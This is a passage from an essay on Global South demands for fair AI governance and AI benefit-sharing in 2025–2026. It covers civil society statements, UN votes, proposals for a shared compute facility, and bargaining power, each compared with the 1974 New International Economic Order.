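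### The July 2026 statement

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of Southern civil society groups, issued a joint statement before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the coalition, published the text. The two networks describe an AI economy in which the South provides minerals, energy, water and badly paid labour, such as labelling training data, while a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity. Their complaint is broader than Singh's, and it describes some of the South's contributions more convincingly, because minerals, water and working hours, unlike data, are used up.

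The two networks' most concrete proposal is a global facility for public compute, which they call a "CERN for AI". The original CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The AI version would be a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers and innovators from developing countries. UNCTAD has made a similar proposal. In 2017 Singh favoured open technologies over traditional technology transfer. By 2026 developers were giving away many capable AI models, but the two networks point out that their users often still depend on private companies' infrastructure.

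Campaigners also want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. The principle comes from environmental law, where all states share a duty to protect the climate but those that did more damage and have more money must do more. Under this principle, rich countries would have to fund AI infrastructure and models in the South. In its May 2026 submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Digital Justice Forum asks for the principle to be the "ground norm" of international AI governance.

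The principle is harder to apply to AI than to the climate. Governments can estimate each country's emissions in tonnes, but there is no agreed measure of the harm done by a country's AI companies. The two networks also do not specify whether China should pay or receive. It counts as a developing country in the climate treaty and negotiates alongside the G77, but the networks name its companies among those that dominate AI.

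The networks want governments to recognise "development sovereignty" over cross-border data flows, a phrase that recalls the "full permanent sovereignty" over natural resources claimed in 1974. That earlier sovereignty belonged to states alone, whereas the networks would also give communities the right to decide how others reuse their data, combined with strong privacy protection. This partly answers the old objection that the NIEO would enrich Southern elites. But governments would still write and enforce the rules, and a government that keeps its citizens' data within the country may find it easier to spy on them. Critics of the information order had a similar worry about newspapers.

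The statement has two other main demands. One is a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations, which would revive an aim that governments abandoned in 1992. The other is a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The NIEO had no real counterpart to this moratorium.

Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reported the statement for Third World Network and added that American services received about 93 per cent of visits to the main language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese services 6 per cent. These figures exclude models that people download and run themselves, many of which are Chinese. Neither Lean's report nor the statement mentions the NIEO, and Singh and Hill did not mention it in 2017 either. These texts resemble the 1974 programme in their reasoning and several demands, but only Progressive International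 presents its proposals as a continuation of it.

### The name at the UN

The UN still issues reports and resolutions on the NIEO. In *Towards a New International Economic Order* (2024), the Secretary-General wrote that the main principles of 1974 "remain valid to this day". Much of the report is about technology. Ten countries account for 90 per cent of patenting in smart manufacturing, and seven for the same share in green technology; all of them except China are high-income. Only 2.7 per cent of people in the least developed countries lived within reach of a 5G network in 2023, compared with 88.6 per cent in rich countries.

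The Secretary-General also said that technology was spreading more slowly between countries, partly because of complex intellectual property rules and trade barriers. His remedies were much milder than Progressive International's. He recommended "more flexibility" in intellectual property and technology transfer, but also "adequate, balanced and effective protection" for rights holders. His previous report on the subject came out in 2022, so the next would be due in 2026.

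UN member states remain divided over the programme. *Towards a new international economic order* (2024) received 133 votes in favour and 51 against in the UN General Assembly, with two abstentions. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a new draft by 130 to 51, again with two abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The full Assembly usually votes on such drafts in December.

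Only six countries voted against the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties in 1974. Part of the increase in opposing votes since then is probably due to the European Union, whose members now tend to vote together and include several formerly communist states that supported the Charter.

The draft also met much wider opposition than others that day. Only the United States voted against a text on industrial cooperation, a subject central to the Lima Declaration, which the committee approved. Many Northern governments will evidently support particular development aims but not a resolution calling for a new economic order. This may partly explain why campaigners who want Northern support avoid the phrase.

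The opponents' comments on related drafts that week suggest some of their reasons. American delegates argued that trade questions belonged at the World Trade Organization, not in the Assembly, and that a draft on tax cooperation was an attempt to replace established rules. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the tax draft did not describe the current negotiations neutrally. Scali had likewise objected in 1974 to the use of the Assembly's majority.

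The South was less united on AI. On 25 November the same committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union that it would prejudge a separate UN process. Canada, jointly with Australia and New Zealand, complained mainly about procedure. Russia's sponsorship may have lost the draft some support, so the vote is an imperfect measure of Southern opinion on AI. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and its rules. Zambia abstained because no funding had been secured for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

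## Proposals to share AI's benefits, and the bargaining power behind them

While campaigners pressed their demands at the UN, a smaller group of researchers, many of them in Oxford, had begun to work out what the leading AI countries and companies could share. They call this AI benefit-sharing. Their proposals resemble several of the 1974 demands and have a familiar weakness, since nearly all of them need the consent of whoever owns the technology. Whether the owners agree depends largely on what the South can offer or withhold in return.

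### Chips, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the options into sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money these systems earn.

The resources for developing AI include compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Governments could buy a shared pool of chips, or donors and cloud companies could pay for developers in poor countries to rent them. Sharing these resources is the option closest to the 1974 technology section, especially its clause on creating "indigenous technology". Receiving chips gives a government more control than receiving cloud credits, which the company can withdraw. Chips are also of little use without engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers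 trained in India stayed there.

Sharing access to finished systems costs less. Companies could charge less in poor countries, or governments could subsidise the price. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. The American export credit bank already finances foreign purchases of American AI, but it approved less than $8 million for them between January 2020 and September 2023. Such discounts would be one example of the technology "on improved terms" that the South asked for in 1974. The developer still decides who may use the system, unless it releases an open model that people can download and run themselves.

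The money could come from companies or taxpayers. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If world output were $100 trillion and the threshold were 1 per cent of that, a company that had promised a tenth of the excess would owe $50 billion on profits of $1.5 trillion. Such promises are easiest to make while the profits look remote. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns but dropped the cap in 2025, when it restructured to attract capital.

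Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up a public fund to buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends abroad. The closest request in 1974 was for rich countries to return the customs duties they collected on Southern exports. Cash gives recipients the most freedom, because they can spend it on anything from clinics to chips. But it is hard to persuade voters to support giving it. Only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

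### A shared laboratory and a safety bargain

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* proposes a global compute facility modelled on CERN. UNCTAD was worried about market power because Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main AI chips, and three American companies had more than two thirds of the cloud market. Chips are easier to spread out than a particle accelerator, so the facility could consist of several centres in different countries, linked by fast networks. Researchers, companies and civil society groups could use it.

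Member governments would presumably share the cost, perhaps with private partners, but UNCTAD gives no budget or formula for dividing it. Nor does it say who would choose between competing requests for computing time. The proposal extends the 1974 clause on joint research, which covered only natural resources and energy. UNCTAD hopes the facility would counterbalance the technology giants, which seems optimistic. CERN costs its members between $1 billion and $2 billion a year, and Dennis and colleagues expected a leading company to spend as much as $1 billion on compute for a single training run by 2027. A facility of CERN's size could support a lot of useful research even if it could not compete with the leading companies.

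*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The money would presumably come from the countries and companies that earn most from AI, and those with the most capable systems would strongly influence what was considered too dangerous to share. Redistribution and technology transfer were both part of the 1974 programme. The limits are closer to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has lasted, but the inequality it created has caused growing resentment.

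Few of these writers look back to the NIEO. Dennis and colleagues draw on vaccine funds, nuclear agreements and CERN instead. UNCTAD does not mention the NIEO when proposing the facility either, although many of the 1974 demands took shape in its meetings. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) takes its precedents from health and outer space. Developing countries have supplied genetic resources for medical research but usually have not received the resulting products, and space technology has mostly served the major powers despite UN declarations that it should benefit everyone.

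*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers TRIPS as a model for technology transfer. TRIPS requires rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but it sets no amount.

### Justice and self-interest

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. Two of their five arguments are particularly relevant to the South's complaints. One is that AI companies build on centuries of shared knowledge and on publicly funded science. A common objection is that nobody has to pay for a public good that comes their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the companies actively gather this knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, so they owe something back.

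The other argument, which would have been familiar to Nyerere, is that those who profit from the world economy's rules share a duty to correct the results. People cannot opt out of that economy, and its rules, which governments enforce with sanctions, often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poor countries. On this view, technology is an unusually powerful way to fulfill that duty.

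This argument partly avoids the old objection about elites, because the claim belongs to individuals rather than states. It is also less demanding than it first appears, because inventors may keep a larger share than others and ordinary sales could satisfy the claim if prices were low enough. Google DeepMind, where Gabriel works, could accept most of the argument without giving away a model.

The main difficulty is giving governments a motive to share. Wiaterek and Snoeij support redistribution but concede that global justice barely influences decisions. Appeals to self-interest may work better, because a government that gets something in return has a reason to keep sharing. For example, leading countries could offer access to AI to countries that adopt safety standards. A country that expects a share of the gains also has less reason to join a risky race to develop AI. Dennis and colleagues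 point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China, since a collision in orbit would hurt both.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* applies this reasoning to American policy. The United States could offer money, or monitored access to its best models, to bring other states into a coalition on safe AI while protecting its own lead. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. The NIEO's supporters wanted both, so benefits alone would have been a poor bargain for them. A donor with strategic motives may neglect the poorest countries, which have the least to offer in return, and can withdraw its support when its strategy changes.

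### In place of oil

The South supplies nothing to the AI industry that is as hard to do without as oil was in 1973.

Minerals are the obvious source of bargaining power, and they can still provide leverage. China's restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 helped bring the United States to a trade truce. But much of that leverage belongs to whoever refines the minerals, which is usually China, already an AI power. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries and alloys rather than chips. An embargo on minerals would also hurt more slowly than one on fuel, because existing chips would keep working for years.

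A large customer base may give a country more bargaining power than minerals do. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand better terms because it is the largest market open to the big technology companies and OpenAI's second largest. Its threat to shut a company out would be credible as long as Indians had another good system to use. Most countries have less bargaining power. Even sub-Saharan Africa as a whole has such a small share of world output that companies lose little revenue there by waiting.

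Data is a weak bargaining tool because it can be copied. It is becoming weaker because developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI systems generate and which can replace some of the data a country withholds.

Rivalry between the United States and China may help more than any of these. *Our Technology*, El Nabolsy's 2023 essay for Progressive International, cites the 1974 Declaration and gives the example of Covid vaccines. India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patent rules, and the United States at first refused. It changed its position in May 2021, partly because it seemed to be losing influence to China, which was supplying vaccines abroad. The agreement reached in 2022 was much weaker than the original request and led to little technology transfer. It let poorer countries make vaccines for five years without the patent holders' consent, but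 left out treatments, diagnostic tests and trade secrets.

Wiaterek and Snoeij are more pessimistic. They expect countries to be pressured to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which would strengthen both powers. Countries that can credibly switch suppliers will probably gain from the competition, but those already tied to one side will not.

### Could smaller countries copy China's railways?

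El Nabolsy uses China's high-speed trains to show how a country can trade market access for technology. In the early 2000s foreign manufacturers had about two thirds of the Chinese market. In 2009 the government told them they could bid for further projects only through joint ventures with state-owned firms, in which the foreign companies would hold 49 per cent. They also had to share their latest designs and make 70 per cent of each system in China. The companies lobbied their own governments for help, but most accepted because each risked losing the work to a competitor. Chinese firms learned the core technologies and now control most of the home market. Earlier contracts also helped, because China had been obtaining foreign train designs since 2004.

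China had other advantages besides the size of its market. The railway ministry was in effect the only buyer, so manufacturers couldn't bypass it and sell to other customers. Chinese engineers already built conventional trains and could use the designs.

El Nabolsy accepts that few countries have these advantages, but thinks that regional or non-aligned blocs could create similar ones. If ten governments agreed to buy AI only from companies that train local engineers and hand over a copy of the model, a company could offer one of them a new data centre in exchange for an exemption. The other nine would then have less reason to hold out. China, as a single government, did not have this problem. Ten governments would also struggle to control which AI services millions of people and firms subscribe to over the internet. And people learn much less about building AI models from using them than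 they learn about building trains from assembling them.

Joint purchasing for public services is more realistic. Governments buy software for schools, hospitals and tax offices, and UNCTAD recommends that developing countries pool resources to negotiate better terms. WTO rules forbid most requirements to use local products, but they generally exempt a government's own purchases unless that government has signed a separate procurement agreement, which few developing countries have done.

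The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) favours coalitions of countries that share a particular need, such as compute or skills, over blocs of North and South. Such coalitions would probably be easier to hold together, though a small one has fewer customers to offer. Countries buying together might well obtain skills training, local data centres and permission to adapt a model, but they would be unlikely to obtain a leading company's methods for training models, which are the equivalent of the train designs.

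### Will AI spread anyway?

This bargaining may be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues accept that market forces alone may spread AI widely. The price of using leading models has been falling rapidly, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make them cheaper to run. Most people will also be able to benefit from AI without building their own system.

In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, about 17 per cent of average monthly income in Ethiopia. If the price fell by 90 per cent, the same use would cost $1.80, less than 2 per cent of that income. Open models also spread without anyone's permission. The best of them are Chinese and are only months behind the strongest closed models.

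This is a good argument against spending much aid on chatbot subscriptions, but it is less persuasive against the other proposals. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and making models cheaper does not provide cables or electricity. The profits from AI will also still go mainly to companies in a few countries.

Cheap AI could even make some poor countries worse off. Suppose a call centre in Manila charges a foreign bank $10 for an hour's work, and AI software can then do the same work for $1. Filipinos can use the software too, but the call centre has to match its price or lose the contract. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode many developing countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries. Countries that export labour-intensive services would then see their terms of trade fall as Prebisch described, but much faster.

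### The security objection

There may be good reasons to withhold some technology. Advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that policymakers might reasonably prefer compute to stay in countries whose governments can prevent its misuse. Most of those countries are rich, so restricting compute to them would exclude much of the South, even if nobody intended that. Some Southern governments could regulate compute adequately, which suggests judging each government individually.

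The risk depends heavily on what is shared. Sharing money carries very little risk, as does sharing a model that only recognises crop diseases. A cloud compute provider can check whether a customer is training a dangerous system, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can block harmful requests.

Under these safeguards, a foreign company can monitor what its users do and cut them off. A country that wants digital sovereignty (the ability to govern the data, infrastructure and software it depends on) needs chips it owns and models it can alter, which are the hardest things to share safely. A government can also cite security when it only wants to protect its companies, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which motive is real.

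### What governments have done

Governments have done more to set up forums and sell technology than to redistribute anything. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, did not oblige any government to provide money or compute, because under the General Assembly's rules it ends with a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global fund for AI.

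In the same month, China and 28 other countries founded an organisation for cooperation on AI. China had proposed such a body in Shanghai a year earlier, when it offered to share its experience and products with the Global South. The new organisation has about a fifth as many members as the G77. It may give its members another supplier and a stronger position in talks with American companies. But China is also a leading owner of the technology. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts its share of AI patents at 69.7 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the United States. Members that rely on models running in China would be as exposed to a change in Chinese policy as other countries are to a change in American policy.

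In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued rules that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and controlled exports of the most powerful AI models. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, and in July it announced a programme to sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Buyers would pay for these packages, and the US government would still decide which exports to allow.

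Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could let other countries come to depend on its models and then threaten to revoke access unless they adopted certain policies. If it carried out the threat, any hospital or ministry that had built its services on those models would have to find a substitute.
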